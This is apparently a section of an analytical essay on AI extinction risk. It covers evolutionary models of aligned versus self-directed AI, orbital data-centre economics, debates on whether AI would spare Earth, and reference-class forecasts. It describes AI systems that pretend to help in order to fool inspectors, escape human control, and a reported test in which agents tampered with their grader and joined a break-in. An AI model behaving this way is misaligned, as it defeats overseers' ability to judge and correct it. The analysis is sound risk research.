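Selection could go on favouring some help and still leave people worse off every year. To find out how much help is needed, Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth of the human population and that self-directed activity lowers it. They also assume that both effects increase as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. The human population can then keep growing, however numerous AI becomes, only if

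f > (H − G)/(B + H).

B is the benefit from each unit of aligned activity, and H is the harm from each unit of self-directed activity. G is the growth rate people would have without AI, divided by the greatest influence AI can reach. For example, if B and H are both 1 and G is 0.36, at least 32% of AI activity has to be aligned.

Lo and Zhao use a required share of 32% in their simulations, one of which has the same numbers as the example above. Selection settles on 20%, so people decline as AI spreads. But this AI depends on people to restore it after each failure, so less of it is restored as their numbers fall. The AI population collapses, people recover, and the cycle starts again. In this model, AI's complete dependence on people protects them from extinction, as Richards and colleagues hoped, but not from repeated disasters.

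The outcome changes when AI can recover by itself. In another set of simulations, people target their help with 98% accuracy but are too few at first for it to matter much compared with what AI can do for itself. If the human population grows quickly enough, its help becomes more valuable, selection favours more aligned behaviour, and both populations flourish. If AI multiplies faster, people decline, their help matters less, and aligned behaviour disappears. People reached safety within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that began from the same starting point and differed only in when failures struck. Early failures slowed AI's growth and gave people time. AI suffered five failures during the first human generation in one run that ended well for people, and one in a run that ended badly.

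The harm, H, needs the most scrutiny because Lo and Zhao assume it instead of deriving it from land, energy or anything else that people need. It works much like the competition coefficient α₁₂. A proponent of the niche objection would say that H is zero, which would make the required share zero or less, so people would survive even if no AI ever helped them. The model therefore can't refute the objection. It shows that if AI does take or spoil what people need, AI's dependence on people may not save them.

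The outlook is better if people also pay for good work in normal times. In the example, selection favours fully aligned behaviour if people reward the instances they choose with at least a third of what an instance normally earns. Today's customers pay AI companies every month, not just after breakdowns, so the version without rewards is probably too pessimistic about the present. But customers pay for what is useful to them, which can still be bad for everyone else.

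Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share, all with AI that can't restore itself. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of a fifth of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%, and choosing more favourable ranges for all four values, without any reward, raised it to 99.7%. They warn that these figures are not probabilities, since nobody has measured the quantities involved. The results vary too widely for the model to support a confident forecast in either direction.

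### Control while it lasts

Even before AI fails, people can influence which systems spread by refusing to fund or release those that behave badly, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that cuts the number of new instances a system can have. In their example, helping takes 10% of a system's resources, pretending to help takes 15%, escaping from human control takes 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Helping is the most successful strategy if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is weaker. A stronger penalty favors pretending, because inspectors' mistakes still penalize honest systems but not good pretenders.

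Lo and Zhao cite a similar real case, a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although this behaviour occurred within one test and did not result from selection over generations, it suggests that fooling the inspectors may take less effort than Lo and Zhao's example assumes.

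Even a well-judged penalty works only while people can enforce it. Suppose people have bred a fully aligned lineage that uses 5% of its resources to help them, but they then lose control and restore failed systems regardless of how those systems behaved. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the lineage's size relative to a self-directed rival would have fallen to about 8% of its starting value.

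## Whether AI would find its resources away from people

If AI systems moved somewhere people can't live, people might lose nothing they need, even if they couldn't control the systems. Supporters of this version of the niche objection accept that AI will expand and need energy and minerals, but they expect it to get these from deserts, orbit and eventually other worlds.

### Schmidhuber's prediction

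Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, has predicted since the 1970s that AIs will move away from people to find resources. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which he argued that AIs will realise that most resources are in space, not in Earth's "thin film of biosphere".

In an interview recorded in 田 (2024), *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber describes how AI would come to use resources in space. Companies would build groups of machines that could mine raw materials, repair one another and make complete copies of themselves, because whoever owned such machines would become very rich. Space is hostile to people but suits robots, and the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so the solar system's economy could become billions of times larger than Earth's is now. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize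 the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that in 2016 he expected trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

Schmidhuber also gives a reason to think that AIs would leave people alone. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argues that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because those are their likely partners and rivals. Frogs are interested in other frogs, he says, and superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He points out that people are much smarter than ants but haven't killed them off, and claims that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. Ants are still abundant, but a 2022 estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues put their total weight at only about a fifth of that of people.

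His frogs are a less reassuring example, because most of the people who drained their ponds or spread their diseases had no interest in frogs. AIs with no interest in people would have no reason to hunt them, but they also wouldn't check what else a new solar farm or mine would destroy.

Schmidhuber has also made statements that don't fit this view. organism.earth quotes him as predicting that AI scientists will be "super interested" in the civilisation that produced them. That might give them a reason to protect people, but it contradicts the claim that they will mostly ignore us. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects many AIs to have goals that partly conflict with human ones, and he expects physical resources to help determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. If so, an AI that used Earth as well as space could have an advantage over one that left Earth alone.

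Schmidhuber had made a related suggestion, to build AIs whose only goal was to find simple explanations for what they observe, because he thought such AIs would value humans as producers of science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop its development, reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective* that such an AI could do much better by building machines that turn a short starting number into complicated data and then reveal the number. Each machine would supply a puzzle with a simple answer, and no people would be necessary. Curiosity about human history is also weak protection, because an AI might satisfy it with archives and a few thousand people.

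### Bardi's treeline

Bardi extends his boundary between sunny and cloudy regions into space. He expects AIs to form a ring of satellites in polar orbit, each with its own solar panels, that would exchange data with Earth but use their power where they produce it. The AIs would mine the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and might keep some mines and panels on Earth. People would have the temperate and polar regions. He thinks there would be fewer people, with less technology, because they would be "mined out". But he also thinks AIs might stabilise the climate to protect their trade with living things.

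He bases this on a comparison of sunlight. He writes that a panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, while the best sites on land average 200 watts "after all losses". The orbital figure is correct for a panel that faces the Sun. The land figure is too low if it measures sunlight and too high if it measures electricity. The sunniest deserts receive about 300 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and a good panel turns about a fifth of that, or 60 watts, into electricity.

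With 300 watts on land, the advantage of orbit is about 4.5 to one. Bardi's figures give about seven to one, but he raises this to between ten and fifteen without showing how. The ratio of 4.5 agrees with Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed cost study by a research group, which estimates that a panel in a suitable orbit yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on land.

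Even a fivefold advantage in energy makes much less difference to the total cost, because most of the money goes on chips. Forethought compared the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years:

| Location | Chips and other computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land, connected to the grid | $25.6 billion | $12.0 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $250 per kilogram | $25.6 billion | $22.6 billion | $48.2 billion |
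| Orbit, with launch at $100 per kilogram | $25.6 billion | $9.4 billion | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, with launch at $50 per kilogram | $25.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.3 billion |

In the most favourable case, which also assumes much lighter equipment, orbit is 19% cheaper than land. That might be enough to attract most new data centres, but it is a much weaker boundary than a real treeline, because trees can't grow above a certain altitude, while data centres on land would still work at a higher cost.

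### Orbital data centres in late 2026

So far, companies have put only test hardware into orbit. Scientific American reports that the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia chip in late 2025. According to Forethought, a Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them.

On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down. By the end of the month, Google had received its first AI response from the satellite. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls this the project's "Hello World" milestone.

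Companies plan far larger projects. SpaceX intends to launch its first computing satellites in 2027, each with about 120 kilowatts for computing on average, and has applied for permission to operate up to a million of them (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). A million satellites of that size would provide about 120 gigawatts, slightly more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2030. Blue Origin has applied to launch another 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

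*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes a calculation by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts annually. The multiplication is right, but launching that much would take about 6,700 flights a year, or 18 a day, by SpaceX's Starship rocket carrying 150 tons each time. US regulators currently allow 145 flights a year. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, each ton of satellites supports only about 24 kilowatts.

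Estimates of today's launch price range from about $1,000 per kilogram (Michigan Public, 2026) to $1,500 (Forethought). Google thinks that orbital data centres will begin to make sense at $200. It estimates that Starship will have to fly 1,800 times before the price falls that far, according to *Data centers dans l'espace* (Rahmoune, 2026), though TechCrunch gave the number as 1,600. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026.

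Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, put the cost of computing in space at up to 100 times the cost on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. Forethought's figures imply a smaller gap for a large project. Launching a gigawatt of satellites at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $60 billion, making the total cost perhaps two or three times as high as on land. Corio's upper figure may be closer to the cost of small early satellites.

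Cooling a satellite is difficult because there is no air to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. A panel at 30°C radiates about 480 watts per square metre from each side. A 120-kilowatt satellite would need about 125 square metres of panel, roughly half a tennis court, plus somewhat more to offset heat from the Sun and Earth. Forethought concludes that cooling could cost less than it does on land, but its estimate assumes radiators lighter than any yet flown.

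Radiation also seems manageable for some kinds of work. Maxwell reports that Google's chips should survive a five-year mission, with roughly one error per million operations when they run a finished model. That error rate is tolerable for answering questions but not for training a large model on thousands of chips for months. Training also requires faster connections between chips than satellites can currently provide.

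Repairs may be a bigger problem, because no technician can replace a failed chip in orbit. If 9% of the chips fail each year, only 62% still work after five years, and the panels and radiators for the rest sit unused. Forethought's totals allow for these losses, but nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit.

Forethought thinks space is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts into orbit during 2031, by which time they might have built 100 gigawatts on land. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts could be working in orbit by the end of 2030, and Forethought finds it credible that most new capacity could go into space during the 2030s. These estimates assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first. If it does, machines could build rockets much faster, but also power stations on land.

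### Why nearby resources would still be useful

A better resource elsewhere doesn't make a nearby one worthless. In 1868, when few settlers wanted the Black Hills of Dakota, the United States recognised them as part of a Sioux reservation. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and three years later Congress took the hills, even though the country still had plenty of other land and gold.

Whether machines would use the poorer sites depends on what limits their growth. Suppose a solar panel yields four units of energy a year in orbit, one in a desert and half a unit in cloudy Ireland, and that making it uses up 0.2 units a year. If machines can make 100 panels and launch all of them, they gain the most by putting every panel in orbit. If they can launch only ten, they put the other 90 in the desert. Once the desert is full, they put panels in Ireland, because each one still yields a net 0.3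 units a year.

Bardi is therefore right that a shortage of minerals could keep machines in the sunniest places, and cheap launches would also help keep them away from people. But rockets are much harder to make than solar panels, so launch capacity could easily limit how many machines leave Earth as their numbers grow. Their chips, rockets and factories would also begin on Earth. SpaceX itself intends to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2027.

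A population that keeps doubling would eventually run short of resources in space too. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, but that is only 31 doublings. At 10% growth a year, machines that already used as much energy as reaches Earth would need the Sun's entire output, including Earth's share, after about another 225 years.

### How much it would cost to spare Earth

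Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* addresses this possibility. A superintelligence could eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Earth would go dark and freeze unless they had a gap to let sunlight through. People who hope for coexistence point out that the superintelligence would lose almost no energy by leaving one.

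They are right about the amount. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The share that Earth intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

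Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would still lose something by leaving Earth its sunlight, even if the loss were small. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with about $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who asks for it. A superintelligence would likewise need a reason to give up the sunlight, and if nothing in its goals favoured human survival, even the smallest gain would be enough reason to keep it.

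This argument is sound for an agent that only wants more of something else, provided that it can use the extra sunlight and that no limited amount would satisfy it. Resource convergence makes the first condition plausible for many goals, but a superintelligence whose goal a limited amount would satisfy might never build so many collectors.

Earth's small share of the Sun's light also understates what an AI would give up by sparing the planet. An agent that wanted to build collectors around the Sun would need solid material, and Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. An agent that left Earth intact would therefore give up a large share of the most convenient rock and metal in the solar system, although it would find far more if it could travel to other stars.

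### Whether slight concern or trade would be enough

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has argued in online exchanges with Soares that an AI may well care about people a little. People often give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, and an AI that learned from human writing might do the same. Even if it valued humanity's survival only as much as a billionth of the Sun's output, it would gain by leaving the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth.

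Arnault's spending supports Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Arnault ignores most strangers, but in 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. That is about a thousandth of his fortune, and more than two million times the share in Yudkowsky's example. Very rich people do give away large sums for things they care about only moderately.

Soares answers that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways that wouldn't leave them free to live as they like. It might preserve their DNA, or keep a few of them in conditions they would hate. So the counter-reply requires the AI to care about what people themselves want, and training may or may not produce that.

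Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented that Yudkowsky's essay refutes only the idea that an AI would spare people because it could trade with them. Shlegeris and many others think an AI might spare people for other reasons.

David Matolcsi defended a kind of trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If people built a safe superintelligence in some possible futures, they could use it to simulate AIs that had seized power and reward those that spared humanity. An AI that had really seized power couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation. If it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward worth a millionth of its resources, the expected reward would be a billionth of its resources, about twice what it would lose by leaving the gap in the collectors.

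This depends on many assumptions. The AI has to take the simulations seriously and value a reward inside one, and people have to be able and willing to provide that reward. If the AI also wanted Earth's metals, the reward would have to be much larger. Christiano's argument needs fewer assumptions, but he doesn't treat it as a guarantee. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of one that kills most people at 11%, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people.

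### What separation would require

Separation would protect people if AI had somewhere else to operate, had a reason to leave Earth alone, and could move without ruining Earth in the process. Orbit could plausibly be that place, though not yet at a competitive price. Better sunlight elsewhere would only affect which sites AI used first, so the reason to leave Earth alone has to come from the AI's goals or from people's power to enforce a boundary.

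Moving into space could itself do a great deal of harm. Machines would have to build the factories and launch sites on Earth before they could leave, and very fast growth on the ground could approach the heat limit before most of them had left. Scientific American reports that independent experts warn orbital data centres could do more environmental damage than those on land. A million satellites would be about 50 times the current number, and a chain of collisions could make whole orbits unusable for everyone, including the operators of weather satellites.

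People on the ground could also threaten machines in orbit. Forethought finds that orbital data centres would be harder to steal from than those on land but easier to destroy, because anyone can see where they are and several countries have weapons that can reach them. A country with few satellites could threaten to fill an orbit with debris. An AI that ran there would therefore have a reason to disarm people even if it had no use for their land.

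## What the answers do to a forecast

Some causes of past extinctions, such as clearing land for other uses, could apply to AI, but others, such as hunting for food, could not. A forecaster who accepts this can drop the species class, give it less weight, keep only the losses whose causes could apply to AI, or keep it whole.

### Dropping the species class

Freitas-Groff uses five reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction within fifty years. Within each class he averages a number of separate estimates:

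| Reference class | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% |
| Previous technologies | 3.9% |
| Product defects | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% |

The simple average of the five classes is about 2.6%. Without the species class it is about 1.6%, so even if the niche objection succeeded completely, it would remove only about two-fifths of the estimate. Elsewhere in the document, Freitas-Groff gives the species figure as 8.2%, which would make the average of all five 2.9%.

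Nearly all of the remaining 1.6% comes from previous technologies and product defects, and neither is strong evidence. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a neutral assumption about the chance of extinction and lowers it for each threatening invention that turned out not to cause one. After n such inventions, the estimated chance for the next is

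1 / (2 + 2n).

Nine harmless inventions, for example, give an estimate of 5%. He expects this method's estimates to be too high because it ignores everything else we know. He also considers product defects one of his least informative classes, since it is hard to say what kind of car recall corresponds to an extinction. Someone who drops the species class because it is a poor match must then rely on classes that may match even less well.

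The effect of the objection also depends on the weights, and is much larger for a forecaster who relied heavily on the species class. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to that class, followed by known extinction threats, and gets an average of 3.75%. Weights of 50% for species, 30% for known threats and 20% shared equally among the other three classes give a similar average, 3.8%. Dropping the species class and scaling up the other weights then reduces the forecast to 0.8%.

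The type of average matters even more. In an ordinary average, one high figure can outweigh several low ones. Freitas-Groff also reports geometric means, which multiply the odds together and take a root, so very low figures have much more influence. Combining his geometric means with equal weights gives a forecast of about 0.09% with the species class and 0.06% without it. Changing the type of average makes a thirtyfold difference, while dropping the class lowers the forecast by less than half under either average.

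### Why no formula settles the choice

Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes can differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every major account of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, discusses Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires but only 1% of philosophers are. Franklin would estimate Jones's chance of being a millionaire from people who share every feature of his that makes a difference to wealth, which here means Texan philosophers. If there are too few of them to count, nobody has a general method for combining the two figures, and Franklin warns that any combination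 of such different figures is unreliable.

AI is in the same position as Jones. The features that matter probably include being much more capable than one's neighbours, needing land or energy that they use, not eating them, and having been built by them. No past arrival had all four. Freitas-Groff's class averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so any way of combining them is partly a convention. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but can't solve it for a single case. The arrival of AGI is a single case, so nobody can check the choice of classes against thousands of outcomes, as an insurer can with claims.

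Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He thinks forecasting from past cases loses its authority when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. He would then reason about causes and accept a vaguer prediction. Some of the best evidence for the method comes from tasks such as finishing homework or Christmas shopping, where the next case is much like the earlier ones. The species class seems to fail his test, since a cat and a human hunter are much more alike than either is like a data centre. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be only the start of a discussion. That is reasonable, but the next step is to look at causes, as the niche objection does.

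### Lowering the weight

A forecaster who is unsure whether the causes carry over can keep the species class but give it less weight. Some evidence supports using imperfect matches this way. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a method combining reference classes with comparisons to similar past cases predicted film revenues better than regression models, which fit a formula to past data. But studios release many films, so they can learn which comparisons work.

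If the species class has weight w and each of the other four has a weight of 1, the forecast in per cent is

(6.3 + 6.7w) / (4 + w),

where 6.3 is the sum of the other four figures. A weight of a half gives 2.1%, and a weight of a quarter gives 1.9%.

Under this option, the weight doesn't show why a person chose it. One person might choose a half because AI doesn't hunt, and another because people can design AI to be safe. A critic who saw only the number couldn't tell which assumption to challenge.

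### Keeping only the causes that AI could share

Splitting the evidence by cause shows what a forecast assumes. Freitas-Groff's species figure rests on 17 estimates of how many species are eventually lost. Nine concern large mammals that disappeared after people arrived in prehistory, five concern living mammals under threat, and three concern mammals introduced to new places. The prehistoric losses make up about 89% of the combined total, and the living mammals about 11%. The figure therefore depends mostly on animals that people hunted, where the niche objection is strongest.

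In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a rough count of threats to species from a 2010 survey of endangered species. He counted about 360 species threatened by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease, 130 by hunting or fishing, and 40 by pollution, climate change or natural disasters. Habitat destruction and the last group together account for about half.

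Suppose, then, that half of the present threats to mammals have causes that AI could share. For the prehistoric losses, suppose it is a fifth. This is a guess, meant to allow for damage such as the fires people set. The species figure becomes

6.7% × (0.89 × 0.2 + 0.11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6%.

The simple average of all five classes is then also 1.6%, the same as if the forecaster had dropped the species class, because the other four classes average 1.6%. If the reduced species figure had been below 1.6%, keeping the class would have lowered the forecast more than dropping it. A critic who thinks the relevant animal evidence shows little danger should therefore want to keep the class.

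Other people would split the causes differently. Steinhardt compares AI to an invasive species, because AI can copy itself and people have had no chance to adapt to it. Counting invasive species as a shared cause raises the shared part of present threats to about 83%. If half of the prehistoric losses also count, the species figure is 3.6% and the simple average is 2.0%.

### Keeping the class whole

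Freitas-Groff keeps the whole class because he sees disease, predation and over-harvesting as forms of the same thing, a species expanding without regard to its neighbours. Splitting the class by cause would also bias the forecast downward, because it subtracts dangers AI lacks, such as hunger, without adding dangers no animal posed, such as the ability to design a pathogen. If the new dangers roughly made up for the missing ones, 6.7% might be as good a starting figure as any.

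But that is an extra assumption, and the species record can't support it. Franklin treats a feature as relevant if outcomes differ on average between cases with it and cases without it. By this standard, how a newcomer affects its neighbours is relevant, because introduced predators raised the extinction rate of island birds and introduced herbivores did not. A forecaster who doesn't divide the class by this feature has to argue separately that AI would be about as dangerous as an introduced predator.

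The options compare as follows:

| Treatment of the species class | Forecast with equal weights | Forecast when species start with half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it whole | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Halve its weight | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Keep shared causes, including invasive species | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Keep shared causes, strict version | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Drop it | 1.6% | 0.8% |

For extinction, the split by cause is the best of the four because better evidence about causes could correct its rough shares.

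These differences are small compared with the disagreement among people who think about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that coming from AI. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they can't show which row of the table is right.

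### Why the result differs for resources

Freitas-Groff separately estimates the share of resources now available to humans that AGI would control after fifty years. The species class gives 6.0%, previous technologies 13.7%, governments and companies 20%, and AI's projected share of the economy 30.5%. The simple average is about 17.5%. Without the species class it rises to 21.4%, so a critic who drops the class to argue that AI is less dangerous ends up with a higher forecast of AI control.

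This happens because the species class has the highest figure for extinction but the lowest for resources. Freitas-Groff divides many of the human figures by the number of ape or primate species, which makes them small. The other classes include all the assets that companies own and a simple extrapolation of how much work machines will do. The figures also don't all measure the same thing, since the one for technologies is the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

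People don't necessarily lose out when AI controls resources, so the 17.5% is not the chance that they lose what they need. An AI might manage half of a company's assets entirely for the owners' benefit, and Freitas-Groff notes that AI control of resources could let humans achieve more.

The split by cause also works differently for resources than for extinction. Hunters can wipe out mammoths without using their grazing land. The resource estimates in the species class, such as the share of land that people use, depend much more on one population taking what others use, which AI could do without needing food. A forecaster can therefore reasonably lower the species figure for extinction and leave the one for resources unchanged.

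### Common mistakes

A forecaster can easily drop a class because its number seems too high and find the reason afterwards. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, warns that statistics "become manipulable" when no principle governs the choice of class. Applying a rule only to high figures is a sign of this mistake. If mammoths are irrelevant because AI doesn't hunt, then asteroids and supernovas, which belong to the class of known extinction threats, are irrelevant because AI is neither. Dropping both that class and the species class gives an average of 2.1%, not 1.6%. Forecasters can guard against this mistake by writing down their rule before they look at the numbers and then applying it to every class.

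Another mistake is to count the objection twice by using the same reason at two steps. Suppose a forecaster removes hunting from the species class, gets 1.6%, and then halves the result because AI has no biological needs. The second cut repeats the first, and it also halves the figures for technologies and product defects, which had nothing to do with biology. A less obvious case involves speed. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would act as slowly as humans did, and under that possibility his estimates based on humans include almost no extinctions in the first fifty years. Lowering his 6.7% because AI would need time to build factories therefore partly repeats a reduction he has already made.

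People also treat AI's present dependence on them as permanent. Steinhardt finds that a species that causes an extinction usually doesn't rely on its victim to spread. AI relies on people now, which is a good reason to expect less danger in the near term. But a forecast for the next fifty years makes a mistake if it cites only who repairs the machines today. Suppose dependence would protect people completely while it lasted, and there is a 30% chance that it lasts all fifty years. If we ignore any protection from dependence that ends sooner, the species figure should fall by 30%, to 4.7%, not to zero.

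The opposite mistake is to go straight from "AI needs electricity too" to human extinction without estimating the probability of each step in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI competes seriously with people for something scarce, a 30% chance that people then lose control of the outcome, and a 10% chance that this loss ends in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is 1.8%, even though serious competition is more likely than not. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AGI with goals that conflict with ours would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. That argument is about agents that each have real power, so it is less reassuring if AI becomes far stronger than people.
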